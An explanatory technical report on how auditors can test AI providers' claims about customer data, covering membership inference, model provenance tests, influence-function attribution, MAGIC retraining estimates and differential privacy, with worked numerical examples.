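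Even with this reference, documents the model had read only once were hard to detect. For 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not previously seen, the AUC was 0.767, but the test caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. Without any reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. For papers inserted eight times, the detection rate rose to about 79%, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

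The experiment also measured how a test can wrongly indicate that a provider trained on a customer's data. Scientific papers that appeared in neither model's training data became easier to predict after the team inserted other papers, and the average gain was nearly twice the gain from inserting a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, if a provider trained on public pump handbooks, A's private pump reports could look like training data even if the provider had never used them.

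### What a negative result is worth

The provider in the pump makers' case wants to prove that A's reports were not in training. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider trained on a report, and uses a test that catches 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In 200 such cases, the test would miss 80 of the 100 members and correctly pass 99 of the 100 non-members. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that the report was a member only from 50% to 80 / (80 + 99), or about 45%. A positive result would raise it to 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%.

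Starting from the same 50% suspicion, and keeping the false positive rate at 1%, the results for other catch rates are:

| Members caught | Suspicion after a positive result | Suspicion after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 79% | 49% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 79% | 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 99% | 5% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

The top row is the rate Banaei and colleagues measured for a single reading. An auditor would learn almost nothing from a negative result on that test. To bring a 50% suspicion down to 5%, the test must catch about 95% of members, and someone must have measured that rate on documents like A's and for the lightest use that would break the promise. Ertan and colleagues also found that membership signals fade when a model trains on paraphrases, so the test is less likely to detect reworded documents.

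Training on a whole collection is easier to detect than training on one document. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would reveal training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. If the same effect held for A's files, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that the model was trained on them to about 17%. By the same calculation, 22 pairs would miss such training only 5% of the time, and a negative result would lower the probability to 5%.

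That would be real evidence of non-use, but for each document A uploads, it must hold back a similar one, ideally flipping a coin to decide which of the two to upload. The provider must also supply a reference model close to the one under test. With an older published version of OLMo as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13 for the same 80%. If the provider trained on only half of the uploaded documents, the average effect would halve, and the auditor would need about four times as many pairs. The measured effect comes from one model with a billion parameters and may not carry over to a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

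### A test designed to show non-use

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, 2026) describes PRISM, a test whose positive result means that a dataset was not used in training. It works because two models that have never seen a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training on the documents disturbs that ranking.

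The auditor needs the target model's log probabilities and a reference model known not to have seen the dataset. For private files like A's, an open model released before A wrote them would do. The auditor then trains a second version of the reference on the dataset while also teaching it to imitate the target. This version stands in for a target that had been trained on the data. The auditor ranks the documents by difficulty under each of the three models. If the target's ranking agrees significantly more with the original reference's than with the second version's, the auditor reports that the target was not trained on the dataset.

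Before Pythia-410m, a small open model, had seen a set of medical texts, its ranking for them had a correlation of 0.84 with the clean reference and 0.42 with the trained one. After Shetty and colleagues trained the model further on a corpus that included those texts, the correlations were 0.33 with the clean reference and 0.59 with the trained one.

PRISM correctly cleared four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, of training on any of the eight datasets. It never cleared the further-trained model of data that model had been trained on. On documents held out from the same eight sources, it cleared that model for seven sets and was inconclusive on the eighth, the medical texts (p = 0.84). An ordinary membership test for datasets, run for comparison, missed three of five datasets that had been in training, so an auditor who took a failure to detect data as proof that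 it wasn't used would have been wrong about those three.

PRISM's failures were the dangerous kind, clearing a model that had trained on the data. With reference models of 70 or 160 million parameters, it did so on three of four datasets. It also risked false clearances when the second reference model imitated the target too weakly. Shetty and colleagues chose a safe setting for the strength of imitation using data whose history they knew, which an auditor of a commercial model would not have.

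For five of the eight datasets that the further-trained model had seen, its ranking agreed slightly more with the clean reference, which points towards non-use. The test did not falsely clear these datasets only because the differences were small compared with the sampling error. For the scientific papers, the difference in correlation was 0.054, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.142 based on 500 documents. If the difference stayed the same with 2,000 documents, the interval would be about half as wide and would exclude zero, producing a false clearance. The p-value measures uncertainty about the choice of documents and does not limit the chance of clearing a guilty provider. Even if the eight attempts were independent, zero false clearances would be compatible with a false-clearance rate as high as about 31%.

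PRISM also assumes that the provider used either the whole dataset or none of it, and its results became unstable with fewer than 150 documents. It therefore can't determine whether a provider trained on 20 of A's 400 files. A PRISM result can support a claim of non-use alongside training records, but should not replace them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Sometimes the auditor already knows which model contained A's data. In the earlier example, a provider trained an April model on A's chats, then released a June model that it says is unrelated to it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such a claim. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been scraped and written over but still shows traces of the old text. Language models also retain traces of their training data, and they retain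 more of the data from late in training than from early in training.

The auditor takes the record of the order in which the April model processed its training text and measures how well the June model predicts each piece. If the June model was derived from the April model, it will predict the later pieces slightly better than the earlier ones. If the June model is independent and the provider shuffled April's data at random, any such pattern would arise only by chance, so the auditor can calculate the false positive rate exactly. The test therefore avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection, because the random shuffle serves the same purpose as the random draw of a canary.

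Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. The method also indicated that a widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented, an accidental finding that gives some evidence that the method works.

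The paper also tests two ways to identify the source model from text alone. An auditor could use them to check whether April's model wrote the exercises used to train June's. The first only counts phrases the text shares with the source model's training data, but it needs a lot of text. Its median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. The second repeats the last part of the source model's training with the data in new orders, and can work with a few hundred tokens.

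A significant result shows that the June model depends on the April run. A null result does not show independence, because heavy further training can hide the connection. In three cases with weak results, the fine-tuned model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The signal may be faint for other reasons, since Banaei and colleagues found that the time at which a model read a document made little difference by the end of a stage in which training steps shrank to zero. Only the provider has the record of the order in which the model read its training data, although Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the provider could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

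### One suspicious answer

Most complaints begin with a single answer. In September 2026 a user of the AI assistant Instinct saw what looked like a stranger's financial document. Language models can invent a convincing bank statement, with a name, address and balance, so the screenshots could not show whether the document was leaked or invented.

The quickest check is whether the details in an output are real. If the output contains bank details, an auditor can ask the bank whether the account exists and belongs to the named person. A real name alone proves little, because a model may combine a common name with invented figures, but a matching name, account number and balance would be almost impossible to invent. In April 2026 the assistant Kimi showed one user a stranger's résumé, including a phone number and work history. The details were real, according to the OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks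 User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026).

If the details are authentic, the model did not invent them, but they could have come from several sources. People post résumés on public job sites, and a model could have learned one there. The auditor should ask the owner where the document had been, and whether the owner had ever given it to the assistant. If it had only ever been in the owner's account, the provider's logs should show whether the running system put it into the other user's prompt, through the document index, saved memory or a cache. If none of these supplied it, the auditor can ask the bare model the same question many times. The account number should stay the same if the model memorised the document, and will usually vary between runs if the model is inventing it.

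A user who reports such an answer should save its full text, the time and the conversation's identifier as well as a screenshot, so the provider can find the right log entries. The provider should preserve those entries immediately, because if logs are kept for only 30 days, a complaint that takes two months to reach an auditor may arrive after the only records that could settle it have been deleted.

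## Whether influence functions can show an absence of influence

Suppose the provider's records show that it trained on customer A's reports, but nobody yet knows whether those reports changed the answer that customer B received in September. Training data attribution scores how much each training document contributed to one output. The provider could compute these scores for B's answer, find that A's reports score close to zero, and offer the result as proof that they had no influence.

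The best-known scores come from influence functions, which estimate the leave-out effect without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

### The formula on ten numbers

Ten numbers have a mean of 11, and one of them is 20. The other nine add up to 90, so removing the 20 lowers the mean by 1.0, to 10. An influence function estimates this change without recomputing the mean.

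To apply influence functions to the mean of the ten numbers, we can treat the mean as a model with a single weight, θ. The model's loss on a number z, which measures how badly it predicts z, is ½(θ − z)². The average loss over all ten numbers is lowest at their mean, θ = 11.

The gradient of the loss on one example is the rate at which that loss rises as θ increases. For the number 20 it is 11 − 20 = −9, so this example pulls θ upwards. The Hessian is the rate at which the gradient of the average loss itself changes, so it measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Here it is 1. The sharper the curve, the less θ moves when one example stops pulling, so the formula multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian. The number 20 carries a tenth of the total weight, which gives

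change in θ ≈ (1/10) × (1/1) × (−9) = −0.9.

The estimate is −0.9 rather than −1.0 because it uses the curvature of all ten numbers. The remaining nine have only nine-tenths of that curvature, and dividing −0.9 by 0.9 gives −1.0.

An auditor cares about an answer rather than a weight. Suppose the right answer to B's question is 12. The model's loss on this query is ½(11 − 12)² = 0.5, and the gradient of that loss is 11 − 12 = −1. Multiplying by the estimated change in θ predicts that the loss will rise by (−1) × (−0.9) = 0.9. Written out in full, the formula is

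change in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the query's loss) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the training example's loss).

The true rise is 1.5, because at θ = 10 the loss is ½(10 − 12)² = 2.0. The formula extends a straight line from the current model, while the loss follows a curve.

### Approximations for large models

In a language model, each gradient is a list with one entry for every weight, and the Hessian is a square table with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 100 million weights, the table would have 10¹⁶ entries, making it too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this problem. All three first compress the gradients with random projections, which shorten each list but roughly preserve how similar any two lists are.

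Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. A training sentence scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in much the same direction as learning from B's answer. TrackStar estimates which directions are common to most gradients and counts those directions less, so that features shared by nearly all text do not obscure what is specific to the answer.

K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its part of the Hessian would have about 348 billion entries. K-FAC replaces these with two 768-by-768 tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, which hold about 1.2 million numbers in all. The approximation is accurate only to the extent that the inputs and gradients vary independently and separate layers do not interact.

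Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar's developers do, so that a few very large gradients would not dominate the ranking. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1 and can rank documents, but it no longer estimates how much the answer would change.

### What the score measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a neural network before that, and in many directions the loss is flat or even curves downwards. Inverting the Hessian then produces unrealistic results. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001, a push of 1 appears to move the weights by 1,000. Analysts therefore add a constant, called damping, to the curvature, which makes the score depend on a number they chose. With damping of 0.1, the same push appears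 to move the weights by only about 10.

In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues showed that such repairs make the formula approximate the "proximal Bregman response" instead of the result of retraining. The score then estimates how B's answer would change if an engineer adjusted the finished model to fit one document less well, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. Dai, Zhou and colleagues accept this reading in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) and do not treat their own scores as direct predictions of retraining.

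In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached a more favourable result by deriving influence functions from the distribution of models that repeated training runs would produce, without assuming that the loss is convex. On their account, the score has a sound meaning, but it describes the training process rather than the particular model that answered B.

The formula uses only the final weights, so it also does not account for when a document was used in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions therefore cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. They could not help a provider that admits to using A's data in one stage show that it did not use the data in the other.

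### Methods that follow the training run

Other methods trace how an example's effect passed through the later training steps. SOURCE (2024) divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this approximation. It fixes the model's starting weights and the data order, so that the same data always gives the same model. It then works backwards through the run from the loss on one query, calculating at each step how the weight of each example in the batch affected that loss. Adding up these effects gives the exact slope of the loss with respect to each training example's weight.

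MAGIC therefore estimates how this particular model would have behaved without certain data, which 196 ordinary training runs could not show in the settlement example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the results with MAGIC's predictions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the removals in exactly the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to it. MAGIC reached 0.96 on a small image classifier, where the best older method reached 0.25. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, it reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. Agreement weakened as they removed up to 20% of the data, because MAGIC's straight-line approximation is less accurate further from the original model.

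The calculation for one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and must be repeated for each new query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by running the calculation on a few weighted mixtures of queries and estimating each query's result from them. The method was tested on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

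MAGIC is harder to apply to long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the whole training run of one with 86 million parameters. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 steps. Even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over that many steps, and the common 32-bit format cannot hold numbers above about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their rank correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

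Short windows worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, windows of 100 steps gave correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, a window of 400 steps gave a correlation of −0.08, although the batch size and the number of steps changed together in that experiment.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a family of methods that need less computation and estimate influence by tracing the training run. They compared the methods' scores with the actual effect of leaving one example out of one training step and then completing the run. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. At the highest learning rates tested, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73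 for GPT-2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B. The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps that followed the example. Scores are therefore least reliable for customer A's data that was used early in a long run.

### Other runs and whole customers

A document's influence score can change even if the document stays the same. *f-INE* shows the same training example receiving a high score when the model read it early and a much lower one when the model read it later. Lee and colleagues compared scores for identical blocks of text across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training procedures. The rank correlations lay between −0.01 and 0.09, so a ranking from one run was of almost no use for another. Patterns for whole types of text did carry over. In every run the team examined, two of the four types of arithmetic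 example were more than twice as common among the extreme scores as in the training data.

The promise to A covers everything A supplied, so the auditor needs the effect of the whole set. Most practical methods add up the scores of individual documents. In the earlier example, suppose A supplied five of the ten numbers and they average 13, while the other five average 9. The five estimates add up to −(5 × 2)/10 = −1.0, but removing A's numbers lowers the mean from 11 to 9, a change of −2.0. For an average, the relative error equals A's share of the data, so it is negligible for a customer who supplied 0.1% of a training set and serious for one who supplied half of a fine-tuning set.

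Overlapping documents cause a different error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Overlap can also make influence look too small. A and C both supplied the 214 °C figure, so removing either file alone changed nothing. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that additive scores ignore all such interactions. The interaction-aware method adds a term for each pair of examples. On six combinations of dataset and model, it tracked the results of retraining without the whole group substantially better than earlier influence methods did. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between models trained with and without it, and estimates the second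 model by making the first one unlearn the group.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show that a total influence score can be badly misleading. Worked examples, one of their four types of arithmetic text, had scores that averaged close to zero because many were strongly helpful and about as many were strongly harmful. Yet when the team left out the worked examples over eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same amount of text at random. Part of the gap is probably because the worked examples had the same format as the test and because the deletion lasted longer than the windows that produced the scores. Even so, an auditor who saw only the average score would have wrongly cleared the type of text that mattered most.

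### A controlled test of three methods

None of these comparisons settles whether a high score points to the true source of something a model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by choosing a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removing every training sentence their filters found that contained it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the first model got a test question right, the removed sentences were the likely reason, and a good attribution method should give them high scores.

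The GPT-2-type models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical patterns involved reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), "there are" with words such as "few", word order in questions with "which", and words such as "anymore" that need a negative. For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the team also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The team ranked sentences by how much more each supported the right answer than a wrong one.

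The table gives results for the two largest text collections. The third column gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property, for whichever of the three methods did best.

| Property | Accuracy with and without the source | Source sentences in the top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few" | 98.1% / 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| Questions with "which" | 58.7% / 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
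| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% / 54.0% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives | 75.0% / 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 18.8% / 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% / 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by shared words without using the model. It found reflexives perfectly because words such as "himself" identify them. Of the three attribution methods, K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

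Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The results for facts are less reassuring. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Some sentences in these groups were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up 22% of the top ten overall. The team attributes this to the scaling of gradients, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. If B's answer gave the temperature at which a seal fails, a public page that only names the seal compound might outrank the report from which the model learned the temperature.

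On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the rest in most combinations of pattern, method and model size. The exceptions were gradient similarity on "anymore" words, and both gradient similarity and K-FAC on reflexives. In those cases the true source did not stand out even on average, although removing it had reduced the largest model's accuracy on reflexives to chance.

The team knew the right answer and could subtract the score for a wrong one, which made the test easier than an audit in that respect. Without that subtraction, the rankings for reflexives and "anymore" words were much less useful. The test was harder than an audit in other respects, because the filters missed some sentences and removing facts had only a small effect. The models were small by commercial standards, and the team trained each with a single random seed.

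### Changing the highly ranked examples

Influence scores can also be checked by removing the top-ranked data and retraining. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) from the rest. Models retrained without these 60,000 sentences lost more accuracy than models retrained without a matched random set, for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting weights. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

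Five of the patterns appeared in at least 60,000 sentences. For these, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. Accuracy fell less than it had when they removed the high-scoring sentences that did not contain it. Searching pump maker A's files for the subject of B's question could therefore miss the files that affected the answer.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that influence scores for a single query tend to be higher for text that resembles the query. They instead scored data against a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil". Their models had learned the trait from fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting they tried, whether they used their own method or conventional influence functions.

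Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got a very different result when they fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They studied whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They either deleted the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most extreme scores or doubled their weight. The effects were weak, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were no more reliable than those of changing random examples. One likely reason is that these models had already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, whereas Dai and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

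Luo and colleagues kept the questions in those same examples but rewrote the answers. This changed the model's behaviour strongly and in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did. So although leaving the examples out had little effect, they would have failed a test of noninterference, because changing their content changed the model's answers.

### From a low score to no influence

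Whether a provider can infer "no influence" from a low score depends on how often influential documents get low scores. A negative membership test depends on its miss rate in the same way. The share of relevant sentences in a top-ten list does not measure this rate, so a method that usually ranks relevant documents highly is not enough.

A score of exactly zero does not prove an absence of influence either. In the example of the ten numbers, suppose the right answer to B's question is 11. The model already gives 11, so the gradient of the query's loss is zero, and every training example scores zero. Yet removing the 20 would shift the model's answer to 10 and raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. A language model's gradient is similarly close to zero on text that it predicts with near certainty, as it often does with text it has memorised. Scaling the gradients hides this problem because it discards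 their size.

Influence scores have no natural threshold separating documents that mattered from those that did not. Unrelated documents also receive small positive and negative scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compared one set of sentences with another instead of using a fixed threshold, which they note would need its own justification. A high rank correlation between predictions and retraining results would not supply a threshold, because adding a constant to every prediction or multiplying them all by ten leaves the ranks unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the older methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

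Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate the error in each influence score without retraining. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. An auditor could use the estimates to find the least trustworthy scores, but they do not put a limit on the error in any one score.

Often A's documents never receive a score. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million sentences to save computation. If a provider scored a random 2% of its training data, it would score about eight of A's 400 documents. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to apply influence functions to 1,000 examples. At that speed, 100 million documents would take about 3.7 years on the same equipment, but A's 400 would take about eight minutes, so an auditor should insist on scoring all of them. A's files can also go unscored if the provider trained on text that another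 model derived from them, because only the derived text can receive scores.

Small effects also accumulate. Suppose each of A's 400 documents has a true effect of 0.1, and each score has an independent random error of about 1. No single document would stand out, but the total effect is 40, while the random error of the total is only about √400 = 20. Adding up the scores would reveal an effect that a list of the top ten documents would miss. But if the method also underestimated each effect by 0.1, the total would be near zero and the effect would stay hidden.

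The evidence on influence scores for whole sources of data is mixed. *Traceprop* (2026) combined scores by source and set a pass mark in advance for how often the method had to rank the right source first. The method passed on three of four collections of tabular data, such as loan records. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged the influence scores of each source's documents and compared the averages with the measured benefit of training on that source. In a small preliminary test, the two rankings were inversely related in several subject areas. Both studies compared sources with one another, and neither tested whether a source with a low combined score had no effect.

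### Choosing a method to suit the claim

A provider that wants to show an absence of influence has many methods to choose from, and they disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as judged by another model, or shared words. Their rankings of documents agreed moderately at best within a family. Agreement between families was low, and it was negligible between the gradient methods and those based on meaning. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, despite negative results from others.

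Suppose each method had a 20% chance of wrongly clearing A's data, and the methods erred independently. A provider who tried one method from each of the four families would get at least one false clearance 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and one who tried all 12 methods would get one 93% of the time. The 93% is too high in practice because methods in the same family share some errors. The provider would not have to disclose the methods that failed to clear the data.

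Even within one method, the provider has many choices. Sindlinger and colleagues compared different ways of applying the same kind of curvature estimate to large models. In a check with 16 pairs of queries per pattern, the rankings from one scheme correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the others. The provider also chooses the damping, the scaling, the sample of documents and the wording of the query. The written scope of the claim should include all of these choices and the pass mark, and the auditor should ask for every result, including those from abandoned attempts.

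The provider should also show that the method can detect influence where it exists. It could insert documents from an invented customer and confirm by retraining that they change certain answers. The fraction of those documents that receive low scores would then estimate the miss rate.

### Using scores together with retraining

Attribution is most useful for deciding where to look. If one of A's reports ranks near the top for B's answer, the auditor can read it, trace how it entered training and test whether the model reproduces it. The ranking can also identify documents that share no obvious words or subject with the answer, as Dai and colleagues found. A high score alone doesn't establish influence, since irrelevant text can rank highly too.

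MAGIC can support a stronger claim when the run is short and the provider can repeat it exactly, as with a brief fine-tuning run on customers' data. Whether it is worth using depends on how many customers and answers are in question. For one answer and 1,000 customers, MAGIC takes about as much compute as three to five training runs, while leaving out each customer in turn would take 1,000 runs. For one customer and 1,000 answers, a single run without that customer's data, with the same starting weights and data order, gives the effect on every answer. MAGIC would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 runs, unless the provider used an approximation such as Chen and colleagues'. In the pump makers' dispute, retraining once without A's files takes less compute than attribution and is more convincing.

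Retraining without A's files to see whether B's answer changes needs a control, because small changes early in training can grow. The provider should also retrain several times, each time leaving out an equal amount of randomly chosen data from other customers. If leaving out A's files changes B's answer no more than leaving out the other data does, the provider has evidence that A's data had no special effect on it.

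To support a claim about all its customers at once, the provider can retrain the model without randomly chosen groups of customers and compare the results with MAGIC's predictions. Suppose it promises that the predicted change in a settlement figure is always within $1,000 of the true change, and 20 retrained models all meet that limit. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of groups could still exceed the limit, and the provider would need 59 successful checks to bring that below 5%. It can then claim that influence is bounded, with a stated error and a stated rate of exceptions.

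The claim covers only the training steps that MAGIC followed. The method needs small changes in the data to have smooth effects, which they often don't at the start of training. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting model. Documents used in those steps receive no score, so the provider must show from its training log that none of them came from A.

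## Limiting each customer's influence by design

Retraining and attribution measure a customer's effect on a model after the provider has built it. A provider that wants to learn from all its customers can instead limit each customer's effect in advance. The standard method is differential privacy, which mathematically bounds that effect whatever data the customers supply.

### One insurer in an average

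The insurers' claims tool is the simplest case. Its limits on settlements keep any one customer from moving the average by more than $100,000, but B could still work out A's figure from the averages before and after A joined. To prevent this, the provider adds a random amount to each average before showing it, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale $100,000/ε. Each published average is then at most e^ε times as likely with A's settlement as with any other figure in its place.

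With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, and the noise has a standard deviation of about $283,000. That hides A's $20,000 effect, but it also makes an average of $1.2 million nearly useless. The same protection requires a standard deviation of only $283 with 40,000 customers, and less than $3 with 4 million. Most of the difficulty in applying differential privacy to business customers comes from the large amount of noise needed when there are few of them.

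### What ε and δ limit

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the usual definition. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Suppose the unit is a whole customer, and S contains every model that would output to B that the seal compound fails at 214 °C. If 1% of training runs without A's data would produce such a model, then with ε = 0.5, at most 1.65% plus δ of runs with A's data would. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so A's data can't make the answer much rarer either.

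The bound holds for anything done with the finished model, as long as nobody uses A's files again. It covers all the answers B receives taken together, including paraphrases and summaries, however many questions B asks. It does not cover a shared document index or a faulty cache, which can pass A's data to B without any training.

An expert witness can also use ε to calculate the most anyone could infer from the answers. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that A's data was in training. Leaving δ aside, when ε is 0.5, no answer can raise that above 62% or lower it below 38%. When ε is 5, an answer could raise it to 99.3%.

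The slack δ matters most for secrets. Without A's files, a model has about one chance in a trillion of guessing a random 12-digit code from them. An ε of 0.5 alone would raise the limit to 1.65 chances in a trillion, but adding a δ of one in a million raises it to about one in a million. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) requires δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of customers, because otherwise a provider could meet the definition while completely exposing a few customers.

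### Clipping and noise in training

Most private training uses DP-SGD, an adaptation of ordinary training that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each step, the program picks a random batch of records, separately computes how each record would move the weights (its gradient), and clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, a public handbook with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full effect, while A's unusual seal report, with a gradient of length 8, is scaled down to 1. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and moves the weights.

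Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, adds up what all the steps could reveal and produces the final ε and δ. Random batches help because a record that rarely appears in a batch has fewer chances to affect the model.

Small shortcuts can break the guarantee. Geyer and colleagues set their clipping limit to the median length of the customers' updates, so the limit depended slightly on every customer's data. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this violates the guarantee.

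### Fifty records from one customer

The definition leaves the unit of data open, and published guarantees often use a single record. Suppose a provider guarantees ε = 0.1 per record, and A supplied 50 records. Removing each record can change a probability by a factor of up to e^0.1, so the bound for removing all of A's data is ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5, a factor of about 148. An answer that 1% of training runs would produce without A's data could appear in as many as 99.3% of runs with it. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 per customer limits the factor to 1.65 however many records A supplied, so in this example it is much stronger than the per-record guarantee, even though its ε is five times larger.

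The slack, δ, grows even faster. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule, under which δ grows by a factor of (e⁵ − 1)/(e^0.1 − 1), or about 1,400, so a δ of one in a million per record becomes about one in 700 for the customer. The rule covers the worst case for any private algorithm. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, so a provider may be able to show a somewhat better figure for its own training run.

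Some customers contribute far more records than others. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. At ε = 0.1 per record, multiplying ε by the number of records gives the most prolific sender a bound of ε = 505, which is too weak to limit that sender's influence in practice.

Chua and colleagues compare two remedies. The provider can keep only a fixed number of records from each customer and account for them as a group, or it can average the gradients of a customer's records and then clip the average, so that 5,000 records can have no more influence than five. Both lower the quality of the model. With at most ten emails per sender, a small model fine-tuned without differential privacy had a perplexity of 19.5, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 19.5 equally likely next tokens. Perplexity rose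 to 28.5 at ε = 8 per sender, and to 35.2 at the stricter ε = 1. The email collection has roughly 18,000 senders, far more than the number of business customers many providers have.

The provider must also account for repeated releases. If it trains a new model on A's data every month at ε = 0.5, the simple bound for a year of models is ε = 6, a factor of about 400. If A and C both supplied the 214 °C figure, the ε bound for removing both customers is twice the ε bound for removing one.

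### Hundreds of customers instead of millions

Geyer and colleagues directly measured the effect of the number of customers. They gave each simulated customer 600 images of handwritten digits, mostly of only two different digits, and trained a shared model with ε = 8 for each customer's entire data.

| Customers | δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 92% |
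| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% |
| 100, without privacy | – | 97% |

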